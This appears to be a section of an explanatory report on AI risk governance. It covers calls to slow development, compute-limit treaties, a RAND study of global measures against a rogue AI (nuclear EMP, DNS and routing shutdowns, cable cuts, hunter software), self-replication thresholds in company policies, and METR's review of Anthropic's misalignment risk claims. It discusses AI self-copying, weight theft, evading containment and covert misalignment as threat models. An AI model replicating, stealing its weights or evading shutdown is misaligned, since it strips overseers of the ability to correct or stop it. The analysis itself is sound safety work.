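Slowing AI research would give people more time for all the other responses. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to pace their development. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. The call and the speedup are consistent if Amodei thinks a company that slowed down alone would only fall behind, but they also show how little a call for restraint achieves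 while competitors continue.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that governments agree to halt dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe uses of AI. Countries could check compliance partly by tracking advanced chips, which are easier to count than ideas. However, a fixed limit on chips would become less strict as software improved. If software efficiency kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the same chips would do about 16 times as much after three years. The agreement would have to lower the limit over time or restrict the research that improves the software.

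Experts had doubts about government action even before these problems became so visible. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based specialists assessed 11 categories of measures for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They were not very optimistic that most were feasible or desirable, and they grew more sceptical over the survey's three rounds. The incidents of 2026 may have changed some of their minds, so the survey is better evidence of the obstacles at the time than of what governments would do now.

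### Last resorts against a rogue AI

If all these measures failed, a government might want to stop an AI that had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three ways the United States might do this. It assumes an AI that threatens people on a vast scale and can survive without human maintenance. It considers only methods that could reach the whole world, work at short notice and be used by one country alone.

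The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics. The effect is strongest when the weapons explode below about 100 kilometres, but each explosion then covers only about 100,000 square kilometres with a strong pulse. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

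Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse's field tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The pulse would be more likely to damage the power grid, which people also need. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes the option is probably not viable.

Shutting down the internet would do less direct damage, but would still disrupt finance, public safety and the control of infrastructure. One method is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routing information that directs data across the internet. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States. Another is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have headquarters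 in the United States, so Vermeer considers this method easier to carry out. But copies of the records elsewhere would keep most addresses working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but data could take other routes. Each of these methods would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

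The remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would spread to the same computers and use up their processing power, while "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue system and delete it. These programs could draw on whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to run on stolen machines. But they would also need to break into computers and adapt quickly, and Vermeer warns that restrictions strong enough to keep them under control might make them too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

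Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, with the nuclear one as an absolute last resort. If one layer failed, the others would be more likely to fail too, because an AI clever enough to communicate without domain names would also be more likely to find new routes through the network and evade a hunter. Trying several options is still better than trying one, but multiplying their separate chances of failure would understate the chance that they all fail.

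The study concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably, so governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. It excludes local measures, such as dividing networks into segments or cutting power to a data centre. Because such measures might contain a few hundred copies of a present-day model, the study is weak evidence about that case, but it is much better evidence that waiting until an AI is everywhere would be extremely damaging.

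### Replication in companies' safety policies

Developers now give replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that it no longer triggers stronger safeguards under Anthropic's policy or delays a release under OpenAI's.

There are good arguments against delaying a model only because it can copy itself. Copying is harmless by itself, and companies have separate thresholds for several of the abilities that could make copies dangerous, including cyberattacks and AI research. Ordinary security can also help stop a closed model from stealing its own weights. Small models that anyone can download have already copied themselves in tests, so almost every new model would cross a threshold based on copying alone, and delaying a closed model would do nothing about the open ones.

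The argument for keeping a replication threshold is that replication affects whether a developer could still switch a model off, and so whether people can correct a mistake, whereas other thresholds concern how much harm a model could do. The ability to replicate is also changing fast, as Palisade's tests of successive Claude models showed. If companies drop the threshold, they have less reason to measure replication and publish the results.

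The case for removing the trigger is convincing for a model that can do little except copy itself, but weak for one that can also break into well-defended networks, because that model could reach better targets and would be harder to recall. A threshold that required stronger safeguards when a model had both abilities would avoid most of the objections to the old trigger.

A threshold also matters only if the company will act on it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the latest version of Anthropic's policy drops its commitment to slow or stop on its own when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and argued that the company can raise industry standards only if it stays at the frontier. Flexibility is useful when tests become outdated within months, but it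 also means that outsiders cannot predict what the company will do when stopping would be costly.

### What keeps the risk low now

METR has assessed how well present safeguards would hold if a model were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

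METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not remove anything, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review covers only one developer, so it provides no evidence about companies that monitor their models less closely or about open-weight models that anyone can run without monitoring.

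Anthropic's own argument also relies on limited capability. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate a catastrophe if a model had severe, unknown misalignment across most situations. It also lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger.

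If METR is right, capability gain will erode the main protection against all three routes at once. Safeguards would have to improve enough to compensate before they were needed for the next model, and the developer would have to judge whether they were sufficient using tests that already barely keep up.
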